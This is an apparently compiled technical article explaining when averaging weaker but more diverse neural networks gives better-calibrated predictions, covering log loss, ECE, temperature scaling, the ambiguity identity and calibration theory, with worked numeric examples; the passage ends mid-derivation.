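# When averaging weaker but more diverse networks gives better-calibrated predictions than a single network

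## Averaging networks and scoring their probabilities

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of trained models, called members, that each make a prediction for the same task, along with a rule that combines their predictions into one. For neural networks that sort inputs into classes, the usual rule is probability averaging, which takes the arithmetic mean of the probabilities that the members give each class. Engineers have long used averaging to get more answers right. It can also make the probabilities more trustworthy, so that diagnoses with a stated 70% chance turn out right about 70% of the time. This matters to a doctor deciding whether a 70% chance justifies another test.

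Averaging the probabilities of several networks can give better predictions than a single well-trained network, even when each network in the average is worse than that one. *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* (2020) reports that averaging smaller networks gave higher accuracy than one larger network of the same design, with less computation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives a starker example from language modelling. On a fixed body of training text, the loss of a single, well-regularised model levels off at an estimated 3.43 however large the model grows. An ensemble of just three 300-million-parameter models has a lower loss than that, and adding more of them brings the loss towards an estimated limit of 3.34. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) proves that, if loss falls with model size and data according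 to certain power laws, an ensemble of smaller models eventually outperforms one larger model at equal training compute.

The 2020 result is about accuracy, and the language-model results are about loss. None of them measures calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the predictions are correct. A change that improves accuracy, loss or calibration can make one of the others worse.

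### From scores to an averaged probability

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The class with the highest probability is the network's prediction, and that probability is its confidence. Probability averaging over $M$ networks gives class $k$ the probability $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_k^{(m)}$, where $p_k^{(m)}$ is network $m$'s probability for class $k$.

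An invented example with three classes (cat, dog, fox) and two photographs is enough to reproduce the puzzle. The last column shows the negative log-likelihood (NLL), or log loss, where lower is better. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class, averaged over the photographs.

| | Photo of a cat: cat / dog / fox | Photo of a dog: cat / dog / fox | Right | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
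| Member A | 0.90 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.857 |
| Member B | 0.20 / 0.70 / 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.90 / 0.05 | 1 of 2 | 0.857 |
| Rival network | 0.50 / 0.30 / 0.20 | 0.30 / 0.50 / 0.20 | 2 of 2 | 0.693 |
| Average of A and B | 0.55 / 0.375 / 0.075 | 0.375 / 0.55 / 0.075 | 2 of 2 | 0.598 |

Both members have worse accuracy and NLL than the rival, but their average matches its accuracy and has a better NLL. The example was designed so that A and B fail on different photographs. If B were a copy of A, the average would be identical to A and also score 0.857. Weak members need to disagree where it helps the average, and the theory of the loss quantifies how much disagreement they need.

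### Accuracy, log loss and calibration

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right, regardless of confidence. NLL depends heavily on confidence. An example contributes 0.105 if the true class is given a probability of 0.9, 4.6 if it is given 0.01, and infinity if it is given zero. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts this as a weakness as well as a strength, since a single mislabelled example can move the whole average. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth, written as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, so the penalty for any single mistake is limited. Some authors divide it by the number of classes and some don't, which makes Brier scores from different papers awkward to compare.

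NLL and the Brier score are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that only the true probabilities achieve the best average score. This isn't obvious for NLL, which depends only on the probability given to the class that occurred. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives an example with three classes whose true probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The expected NLL of a forecast $s$ is $-(0.8 \ln s_1 + 0.2 \ln s_2)$, which is minimised by forecasting 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Raising the first probability to 0.99 lowers the NLL slightly in the 80% of cases where the first class occurs, but raises it far more in the 20% where the second does.

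Calibration is agreement between confidence and results. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as perfect when, among all predictions with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right. A network is overconfident when its confidence runs above its accuracy and underconfident when it runs below. Since real confidences rarely repeat exactly, researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence (often 15) and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

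$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence.

Suppose three models each classify the same five photographs, three of cats and two of dogs. Two of the models get the same four right, but one is always 80% confident and the other always 99%. The third predicts "cat" with 60% confidence whatever the photograph shows, because 60% of the photographs are of cats.

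| | Accuracy | NLL | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 80% confident | 80% | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0 |
| Always 99% confident | 80% | 0.929 | 0.196 | 0.19 |
| Class frequencies only | 60% | 0.673 | 0.240 | 0 |

The first two models have the same accuracy but differ in NLL and ECE, and nearly all of the 99% model's loss comes from its one mistake. The third model is perfectly calibrated but useless, because its output is the same for every photograph. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020), on medical prediction, likewise notes that a forecast of the class frequencies is perfectly calibrated but entirely lacks sharpness. Proper scores reveal this problem because they measure both calibration and sharpness. Lane gives the standard decomposition of the score as reliability (the calibration error) minus resolution (how far outcomes vary with the forecast) plus an uncertainty term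 that depends only on the data. For the frequency model, the first two terms are zero, so the uncertainty term accounts for its entire score of 0.673.

A subtler version of that model can pass a careless evaluation. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) kept every class prediction of a popular image classifier but replaced all its confidences with one constant, its accuracy on 10,000 held-out images. They spread the remaining probability evenly over the other classes. On 40,000 test images from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, accuracy stayed at 85.14% and ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, which would look like a large improvement in a paper that reported only those two metrics. But NLL more than doubled, from 0.65 to 1.45.

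Chidambaram and Ge list two well-known studies of how ensembling affects calibration among the papers that reported only accuracy and variants of ECE. They don't dispute the studies' findings. A claim that averaging "improves calibration" is much more convincing, though, when the study also reports NLL.

ECE has other faults. It usually measures calibration only for the top class, it jumps when a prediction crosses a bin's edge, and it shrinks for the same model as the test set grows, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

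Accuracy can also improve while NLL gets worse within a single training run. Guo and colleagues saw this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its NLL on test images rose. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident, but its accuracy on new images doesn't justify that extra confidence.

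### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the fix for miscalibrated confidence that takes the least compute, and it works on a single network. It divides all of the network's logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax. For example, dividing the logits 2, 1 and 0 by $T = 2$ changes the probabilities from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. Values of $T$ above 1 bring the probabilities closer together, and values below 1 spread them further apart. Practitioners choose the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on held-out data.

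Dividing a single network's logits by a positive temperature never changes which one is largest, so the network's predictions and accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this is the only linear rescaling of the logits with that property. They also warn that if the network makes no mistakes on the held-out data, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which would make the network completely certain of every prediction.

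Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling, which fits a single number, to cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. Fitting that number takes a fraction of a second, so any calibration benefit from averaging several networks should be compared with the benefit from temperature scaling.

An ensemble can be temperature-scaled before or after its members' probabilities are averaged. Scaling before averaging can change the predicted class, and therefore the accuracy, which scaling a single network cannot do. Suppose three members give "cat" probabilities of 0.99, 0.20 and 0.20, and "dog" the rest. The average for cat is 0.463, so the ensemble predicts dog. If each member is first scaled with $T = 2$, the probabilities for cat become 0.909, 0.333 and 0.333, which average 0.525, so the ensemble predicts cat. Scaling after averaging leaves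 the predicted class unchanged. The average has no logits to scale, but Mattei and Loureiro show that the logarithms of the probabilities work equally well. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, compared scaling after averaging with applying one shared temperature before it, and found that the two perform about equally in practice.

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that newer image models were underconfident on familiar data, unlike the overconfident networks in the 2017 study. Overconfidence is therefore no longer a general rule for neural networks, though people treated it as one for years. One of the newer models, ConvNeXt, had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016. Averaging tends to lower confidence, which helps overconfident members and can hurt underconfident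 ones.

Temperature scaling can also work poorly under distribution shift, when test data differ from training data. Hekler and colleagues found that on heavily corrupted images, it gave one newer model, EVA, a worse ECE than no correction.

### Ways to make members differ

Two networks with the same design and the same data still end up different if they start from different random weights. Anyone who wants more variety than that has several things to change from member to member:

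- the order of the training examples, or the examples themselves, for instance a different random sample for each member;
- the augmentation, meaning the random crops, flips or blends that training applies to the inputs;
- the architecture, or settings such as the strength of regularisation;
- the loss, for instance squared error in place of NLL;
- the target labels, for instance 0.90 / 0.05 / 0.05 in place of a flat 1 / 0 / 0;
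- the pretraining task, for instance matching pictures to captions in place of naming the object in them.

The training objective consists of the loss, target labels and pretraining task. Changing it is more radical because the networks then learn to do different things, and some may be clearly weaker. Whether the added diversity makes up for that weakness is an old question, and two well-known methods lead to opposite answers.

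### Random forests and deep ensembles

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) describes a method that deliberately weakens individual decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no splits on its variables. Each tree learns from a random resample of the data that leaves out about a third of the examples, and each split can use only a few randomly chosen variables. The trees then vote. On a task of recognising printed letters, the forest's error was 3.5%, against 19.8% for its individual trees. This gap somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because it compares the forest with trees weakened by the randomisation rather than with the best possible single tree. These error rates are also based on votes and don't measure calibration.

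Breiman also proved why such a trade can work. The forest's error is at most

$$\frac{\bar\rho\,(1 - s^2)}{s^2}$$

where $s$ is the strength of the trees (on average, how far the vote for the right class exceeds the vote for the most popular wrong one) and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between trees. With $s = 0.6$ and $\bar\rho = 0.2$ the bound is 0.36. Weaken the trees to $s = 0.5$ but halve the correlation to 0.1, and it drops to 0.30. Breiman expected the bound to be loose and offered it as a guide to what matters, not as a forecast of error.

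Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained every neural network in an ensemble on all the data with the same design and loss, and varied only the random initialization and the order of the examples. On ImageNet, one network had an error of 22.2% and an NLL of 0.959. An ensemble of five had 19.1% and 0.809, and an ensemble of ten had 18.7% and 0.789. More than half of the total improvement in NLL came from adding the second network.

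They also tried random resampling, which made things worse. A standard resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples, and deep networks perform much worse with less data. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) review the many later attempts to add variety through architecture, data, settings or objective, and conclude that few improved more than modestly on the plain recipe. But the plain recipe doesn't test the case of weaker networks, because each of its members is about as good as the single network it is compared with.

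## Theory of the loss: when disagreement outweighs weaker members

Random forests improve when their trees are made weaker, while deep ensembles get worse when resampling leaves each network with less data. Both results can be explained by one equation, in which an ensemble's loss equals the average loss of its members minus a term that measures how much they disagree. Weakening the members lowers the ensemble's loss if the disagreement term grows by more than the average loss does.

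### The identity for squared error

In 1994 Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived the equation for networks that predict a number instead of a class. If the true value is $y$, member $m$ predicts $f_m$ and the average of the $M$ predictions is $\bar f$, then

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m - y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m - \bar f)^2$$

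The first term on the right is the members' average squared error. The second is their spread around their own mean, which Krogh and Vedelsby called the ambiguity. Brown, Wyatt and colleagues (2004) give a short proof in *Diversity Creation Methods*. They write each member's error as $(f_m - \bar f) + (\bar f - y)$ and square it, which gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term disappears when averaged over the members because deviations from a mean sum to zero.

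Suppose the true value is 10 and two members predict 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. Each prediction is 3 away from their mean of 11, so the ambiguity is 9 and the ensemble's squared error is 10 − 9 = 1.

The ambiguity doesn't involve $y$, so measuring it doesn't require labelled data. It also can't exceed the members' average error, because the left-hand side, the ensemble's error, is never negative. So if members disagree strongly about an input, their average error on it must be large. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose training examples. Five networks that got labels for the inputs they disagreed on most learned faster than five that got labels for randomly chosen inputs.

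"Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning" states, "We want the networks to disagree!", as long as their individual errors don't rise. It also tests what happens when those errors may rise. Five small networks learned a square wave from 200 examples, with a different 40 held back from each. Training on less data should make each network less accurate and increase disagreement among the five. The ensemble's error was the same as when every network saw all 200 examples. In other set-ups, holding back data sometimes lowered the ensemble's error and sometimes raised it.

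### The identity for log loss

Classifiers need the same equation for NLL. Let $p_m$ be the probability that member $m$ gives the true class of some example. The members' average loss is $-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \ln p_m$, which is minus the log of the geometric mean of the $p_m$. With probability averaging, the ensemble's loss is minus the log of their arithmetic mean. Subtracting one from the other gives

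$$\text{average member loss} - \text{ensemble loss} = \ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\right) - \ln\left(\prod_m p_m\right)^{1/M}$$

The difference is never negative, because an arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean of the same numbers. The general name for such a difference is the Jensen gap, after Jensen's inequality, by which the value at the average, on a curve that bends upwards, is never more than the average of the values. For squared error, the Jensen gap is the ambiguity. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Best Deep Ensembles Sacrifice Predictive Diversity* that the gap is a natural measure of diversity for both losses.

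Whether averaging helps can depend on which way the loss function curves. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a professor who tells students that they all missed in the same direction, then marks them down by the square root of their error, which is a concave penalty rather than a convex one. If two students are out by 1 and 9, their penalties are 1 and 3, an average of 2. Their averaged answer is out by 5 and gets a penalty of 2.24, so they would do better on average by picking one of the two answers at random.

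For log loss, the gap depends on the ratio between the probabilities that members give the true class, and hardly at all on the absolute difference. Two members that give the true class 0.94 and 0.86 have a gap of 0.001. Two that give it 0.10 and 0.02 differ by the same 0.08 but have a gap of 0.294. Most of the gain from disagreement therefore comes from examples that at least some members get badly wrong. Disagreement about the wrong classes adds nothing to the gap. If two members both give the true class 0.5 and divide the rest differently, the gap on that example is zero.

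### The break-even condition

Rearranging the identity gives the condition that governs the whole subject. Weaker members beat a single network on NLL exactly when

$$\text{Jensen gap} \;>\; \text{members' average loss} - \text{single network's loss}$$

Here is one example worked through.

| | Probability given to the true class | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Member 2 | 0.30 | 1.204 |
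| Average of the two losses | | 0.655 |
| Average of the two predictions | 0.60 | 0.511 |
| Single network | 0.55 | 0.598 |

The members' average loss is 0.655, which is 0.057 higher than the single network's loss of 0.598. Averaging their predictions reduces the loss to 0.511, a Jensen gap of 0.144. Because this gap is larger than the members' deficit, the ensemble's loss is 0.087 lower than the single network's. The single network would have had the lower loss if it had given the true class a probability above 0.60.

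On one example, the condition holds whenever the members' mean probability is higher than the single network's. Over a whole test set, both sides of the condition are averages, and members can fail on different examples. In the earlier case with photographs of a cat and a dog, members A and B had a Jensen gap of 0.259, which was larger than their deficit of 0.164 against the rival.

Abe and colleagues plot the members' average NLL against the Jensen gap. The ensemble's NLL equals that average minus the gap, so ensembles with equal NLL lie on the same diagonal line. If a change to training raises the members' average NLL by 0.05, it has to increase the gap by more than 0.05 to lower the ensemble's NLL.

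### Bias, variance and diversity

The identity describes one finished ensemble. To see where a large gap might come from, it helps to imagine running the same training recipe many times, with fresh data or fresh starting weights. The predictions scatter around some central prediction. The loss of that central prediction is the recipe's bias, and the scatter around it is the variance. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, proved that an ensemble's expected loss is

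$$\text{noise} + \text{average bias} + \text{average variance} - \text{diversity}$$

where noise is the part that no model can predict and diversity is the expected disagreement of the members around the ensemble's prediction. The result holds for every Bregman divergence, a family of losses that measure how far a convex curve rises above its tangent line. Squared error belongs to the family, and so does the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which equals the log loss when each example has one definite label.

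If all members are trained with the same recipe, diversity can't exceed their average variance. Averaging can remove that variance but not the bias. Wood and colleagues measured this on California house prices, where a single decision tree of limited depth had a squared error of 0.47 and 30 full-depth trees together had 0.30. About 0.28 of the 0.30 was bias, which adding more trees would not have removed.

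Training for averaging should therefore aim for low bias and tolerate the variance that makes each member worse. In *Learning with ensembles*, Sollich and Krogh solved the simple case of an ensemble of linear models exactly. They found that large ensembles do better when their members have too little regularisation and overfit, which makes them weaker individually.

The ensembles were large, which matters because diversity rises as an ensemble grows, while the members' average bias and variance stay the same. In an experiment by Wood and colleagues on handwritten digits, a random forest did worse than plain bagging when both had few trees, but better as both added more. Plain bagging resamples the data but lets each split use any variable. Two or three weak members may therefore have too little diversity to make up for their weakness, even when twenty of the same kind would have enough.

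But members can also be weak because of their bias. On the same digits, Wood and colleagues compared ensembles of networks with 20 hidden units and with 100. The small networks were much more diverse, but their ensemble still performed worse because their average bias and variance were too high for the diversity to offset.

Combining networks trained with different recipes can reduce bias, which adding more networks from one recipe can't do. Suppose networks trained with one objective predict 12 on average, networks trained with another predict 8, and the truth is 10. Either kind alone has a squared bias of 4, however many networks are averaged. An equal mix of the two has a central prediction of 10 and no bias. Wood and colleagues call this reduction the disparity, and it is the main theoretical argument for varying the training objective. The argument depends on the recipes erring in different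 directions. If the second objective led to 14 instead of 8, the mixture would centre on 13, with a squared bias of 9. That is slightly better than the average for the two recipes (10) but much worse than the first recipe alone (4).

Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling over Classifiers*, looked for this effect in image classifiers on CIFAR-100. Mixing networks of 28, 40 and 52 layers lowered the bias a lot and raised the variance a little, and the mixture had a better NLL than an ensemble of only 40-layer networks with about the same number of parameters. Mixing widths also lowered the bias, but the variance rose enough that the mixture only matched an ensemble of equal size and uniform width. The experiment supports the mechanism, but all of these networks shared an objective, so it doesn't show how much bias a change of objective would remove.

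### Averaging probabilities or averaging logits

The diversity term in the formula from Wood and colleagues does not depend on the label only if the ensemble combines its members with the type of mean that suits the loss. This is the ordinary mean for squared error and the normalised geometric mean for log loss. The normalised geometric mean is the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each class, divided by the total $Z$ so that the results sum to 1. Averaging the networks' logits and applying softmax gives the same result.

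With logit averaging, the gap between the members' average loss and the ensemble's loss is $-\ln Z$ whichever class is true, but with probability averaging the gap depends on the true class. For example, two members might give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and the second 0.1 and 0.7.

| True class | Members' average loss | Probability averaging: loss (gap) | Logit averaging: loss (gap) |
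|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.655 | 0.511 (0.144) | 0.412 (0.243) |
| Second | 1.330 | 0.916 (0.413) | 1.087 (0.243) |

Probability averaging gives the first class 0.600. Logit averaging gives it 0.663, because it weights more certain predictions more heavily and the member at 0.9 is more certain than the member at 0.3. Logit averaging has the lower expected loss if the first class is true in more than about 63% of such cases, and otherwise probability averaging does.

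Wood and colleagues call the label-dependent term "dependency" rather than "diversity". Their theorem splits the loss to give a label-free measure of diversity only when probabilities are combined by their geometric mean, so it doesn't support using such a measure with the arithmetic mean. They don't claim that the geometric mean predicts better.

Gupta and colleagues proved that averaging the logits of networks trained with the same recipe leaves the bias unchanged, while averaging their probabilities can raise or lower it. *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences* (2022) likewise concludes that lowering the variance at constant bias requires replacing the plain mean. According to Wood and colleagues, even when probability averaging raises the bias, the rise is always smaller than the fall in variance, so the ensemble's expected loss is no higher than the members'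 average.

When Gupta and colleagues averaged wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both rules reduced the variance by similar amounts, but probability averaging also reduced the bias and so had the lower NLL. The theory does not guarantee the same result on other data.

Weak members add a practical reason to average probabilities rather than logits. If one of two members gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.001, probability averaging gives it 0.45, for a loss of 0.80. In a two-class problem, logit averaging gives it 0.087, for a loss of 2.45, because one very confident mistake can largely override the other member's correct prediction. The same confidence lowers the loss when it is justified, so this argument applies to members that are both weak and overconfident.

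### The best member can still win

Every guarantee so far compares the ensemble with its average member. As Brown and colleagues point out, one member may well beat the ensemble on a given input, and the identity guarantees only that averaging is no worse than choosing a member at random. With a validation set, one can instead choose the member that scores best on it. If two members have NLLs of 0.30 and 1.20, their average is 0.75, and the gap between that average and the ensemble's NLL must exceed 0.45 for the ensemble to beat the better member. This is the break-even condition with the best member as the single network.

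Human forecasts show how weak the guarantee can be. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, analysed almost 10,000 sets of economic forecasts from a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The average forecast beat every individual in less than 2% of cases and most individuals in less than 70%, although the identity necessarily held in all of them. However, beating every individual on each question is harder than beating the best forecaster over many questions, which is closer to how people compare networks.

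Averaging probabilities limits how much weaker members can increase the loss. The mean of $M$ probabilities is at least $1/M$ of the largest, so the ensemble's NLL can exceed its best member's by at most $\ln M$, which is 0.69 for two members and 1.61 for five. Unequal weights can limit the increase further. Krogh and Vedelsby showed that under squared error the best weight for a member is sometimes zero, because it is either too inaccurate or too similar to the others.

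### Accuracy has no guarantee

Averaging doesn't even guarantee that the ensemble is at least as accurate as its average member. In the next table, three members classify five photographs into two classes. Each entry is the probability a member gives to the true class, so an entry below 0.5 is a mistake.

| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Photo 5 | Right | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
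| Member A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3 of 5 | 0.673 |
| Member B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3 of 5 | 0.673 |
| Member C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3 of 5 | 0.673 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 2 of 5 | 0.662 |

Averaging improves the NLL, as it must, but lowers the accuracy from 60% to 40%. A majority vote would make the same three mistakes. The members agree where they are right, but on each of the last three photographs only one member is right and the others outvote it. Wood and colleagues relate this to an older distinction between "good" diversity, dissent from a correct majority, and "bad" diversity, dissent from a wrong one. They also proved that for accuracy, no rule for combining members has a term for the benefit of diversity that can be computed without labels, so whether dissent helps depends on which members are right.

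Adding members to a vote doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. If the members err independently and each is right more than half the time, a vote is guaranteed to improve on them. Networks that learn from the same data don't err independently, because some inputs are hard for all of them. *Odds Law* (2026) treats the members as independent only when the shared cause of error is held fixed, and proves that as the vote grows, its error approaches the share of cases in which a member is right less than half the time. Suppose members are right 90% of the time on the easy 55% of inputs and 30% of the time on the rest. Each member is then wrong 37% of the time, but the vote's error approaches 45% as members are added.

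### Can the identity show that diversity helps?

The most serious criticism of the identity is that people read it as advice to increase diversity. The ensemble's error equals average error minus diversity, but Reia and Fontanari call it incorrect to conclude that more diversity means less error, because the two terms depend on the same predictions and can't vary independently. In the worked example above, replacing the members at 0.9 and 0.3 with members at 0.7 and 0.5 lowers the Jensen gap from 0.144 to 0.014 and the average loss from 0.655 to 0.525. These reductions are equal, so the ensemble's loss stays at 0.511.

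*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) more sharply criticizes how the social scientist Scott Page used the squared-error identity to argue for diverse groups. In its example with two forecasters, diversity rises from 0.04 to 0.14, but the squared error of their average also rises, from 0.0025 to 0.1056, because the forecasters' average individual error grows by more than their disagreement. The LessWrong essay adds that the identity is a tautology that would hold even if someone weighed the experts in pounds and treated the results as forecasts of the oil price.

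The critics also have data, though it is weaker evidence than the algebra. Among the economic forecasts, Reia and Fontanari found that greater diversity went with greater error of the average. In *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, Nobre and Fontanari (2020) asked people to estimate the number of sweets in a jar, the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book, and found no significant correlation between diversity and the error of the average. But correlations across questions also reflect how hard each question is. When a quarter is hard to forecast, forecasters disagree more and also make larger errors. Reia and Fontanari separated short-range from long-range forecasts for this reason, but could not hold difficulty fixed within each range. The correlations therefore don't show how a more varied group would do on the same question.

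The algebraic objection is right, and careful users of the identity accept it. Krogh and Vedelsby included their proviso from the start. Page wrote in a later book that choosing the most diverse group makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate one. Brown and colleagues traced the problem to a variance term that appears in both halves of the equation. Increasing the ambiguity alone therefore also increases the average error, which is a difficulty for any training that rewards disagreement.

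According to Wood and colleagues, greater diversity does cause lower expected loss when bias and variance stay fixed. Adding more members trained the same way meets that condition. When they varied only the number of members, diversity explained over 99% of the variation in how far the ensemble's error fell below its members' average. When they fixed the number at ten trees and varied the depth, which also changes bias and variance, diversity explained about 59%. Like changing tree depth, using a new training objective changes bias and variance. It affects both the members' average loss and the Jensen gap, and the only way to find out which changes more is to train the networks and measure both.

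## Theory of calibration: why averaging lowers confidence

The effect of averaging on confidence is easier to predict than its effect on loss. An ensemble is never more confident, on average, than its members, and it becomes less confident as they disagree more about which class to choose. This helps when the members are overconfident. But if they are already well calibrated and averaging improves accuracy, the ensemble is underconfident.

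### The confidence inequality

Let $k^*$ be the class that an ensemble of $M$ members chooses for some input. The ensemble's confidence is the mean of the probabilities that the members give $k^*$. No member gives $k^*$ a higher probability than it gives its own top class, so

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p^{(m)}_{k^*} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \max_k p^{(m)}_k$$

The left side is the ensemble's confidence, and the right side is the members' average confidence in their own choices. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) bases its analysis on this inequality. In the earlier cat photo example, member A was 90% confident in "cat" and member B was 70% confident in "dog", so their average confidence was 80%. Their ensemble chose "cat" with 55% confidence.

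The two sides are equal when all members choose the same class. If two members give "cat" 0.95 and 0.65, the ensemble's confidence is 0.80, the average of the two. So the ensemble's confidence falls below its members' average only when they choose different classes, whereas the Jensen gap is positive whenever they give the true class different probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2021) uses a broader measure of uncertainty, the entropy $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The entropy of the averaged prediction is at least the average of the members' entropies, and it is strictly higher if their predictions differ at all.

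To see what this does to calibration, take accuracy minus mean confidence over a test set, and call it the gap. A positive gap means underconfidence and a negative one overconfidence. Then

$$\text{ensemble's gap} = \text{members' average gap} + \text{accuracy gain} + \text{confidence drop}$$

where the gain and the drop compare the ensemble with its average member. The confidence drop is never negative. Suppose the members are 70% accurate and 80% confident, and the ensemble is 76% accurate and 74% confident. Averaging has moved the gap from −10 points to +2, which is a clear improvement. If the members had been calibrated to start with, the same gain and drop would have left the ensemble underconfident by 12 points.

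If averaging lowers accuracy more than confidence, calibrated networks can produce an overconfident ensemble. In the earlier example with five photographs, accuracy fell from 60% to 40% but mean confidence only from 60% to 56%. Averaging trained networks seldom lowers accuracy. In all the image experiments below with reported accuracies, averaging networks of the same design raised accuracy.

### Calibrated members and the limit on accuracy

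Wu and Gales turn the inequality into a limit on accuracy. They call a model globally calibrated for its top label if its mean confidence over the whole test set equals its accuracy. This is a weak requirement, because a model can meet it by being overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. Their Proposition 1 states that if all the members and the ensemble meet it, the ensemble is no more accurate than its average member. The proof takes one line:

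$$\text{acc}_{\text{ens}} = \text{conf}_{\text{ens}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{conf}_m = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{acc}_m$$

The first equality holds because the ensemble is calibrated, the inequality is the one above, and the last equality holds because the members are calibrated.

An ensemble that is more accurate than its average member therefore can't be calibrated if all its members are. Wu and Gales recommend calibrating the ensemble rather than its members, since only the ensemble's predictions are used. They consider the theory incomplete. The limit need not hold within a narrow band of confidence, because an input can fall in one band for the ensemble and in other bands for its members. But a model calibrated in every band is also calibrated globally, so the overall limit still applies to it.

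The limit disappears if calibration covers all labels instead of just the chosen one. Global calibration over all labels means that, for every class, the mean probability a model gives it equals the share of inputs that belong to it. If half the photographs show cats and every member gives "cat" a mean probability of 0.5, the ensemble does too, because it averages the members' probabilities. An ensemble of members calibrated in this way is therefore also calibrated, however much accuracy improves (Proposition 2). The same reasoning fails for the top label because the members' confidences can refer to different classes. If one member's 0.9 is for "cat" and another's 0.7 is for "dog", the ensemble's confidence is not the average of those two numbers.

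An invented example with photographs of four cats and four dogs illustrates both propositions. Each of three ensemble members is always 75% confident and classifies six photographs correctly, getting one cat and one dog wrong. No two members misclassify the same photograph. The ensemble gives the true class a probability of 0.75 on the two photographs that every member gets right and 0.583 on the other six. It is badly underconfident, because it classifies all eight correctly with a mean confidence of only 62.5%. But its mean probability for "cat" is still 0.5, which matches the share of cats in the set.

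Matching the overall class frequencies is a much weaker requirement than being calibrated at every level of probability. Wu and Gales show this with a simulation of a million items in four classes. Each of ten ensemble members pairs up the items at random and gives both items in a pair the mean of their true probabilities. Every member is perfectly calibrated, but the pairs differ between members. The ensemble's calibration error is 0.07 on a measure that pools the probabilities of all classes. If all predictions go into a single bin, that error falls to zero, as it must by Proposition 2, but the ECE for the chosen class does not.

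### Averages of calibrated forecasts

Statisticians call a weighted average of probabilities a linear pool, and they knew it was underconfident before work on deep ensembles. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) showed that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness.

For two classes, Rahaman and Thiery give a short derivation that leads to the same conclusion. Let $y$ be 1 if an event happens and 0 if not, let $p$ be its forecast probability, and define

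$$D = \mathbb{E}\left[(y-p)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p)\right]$$

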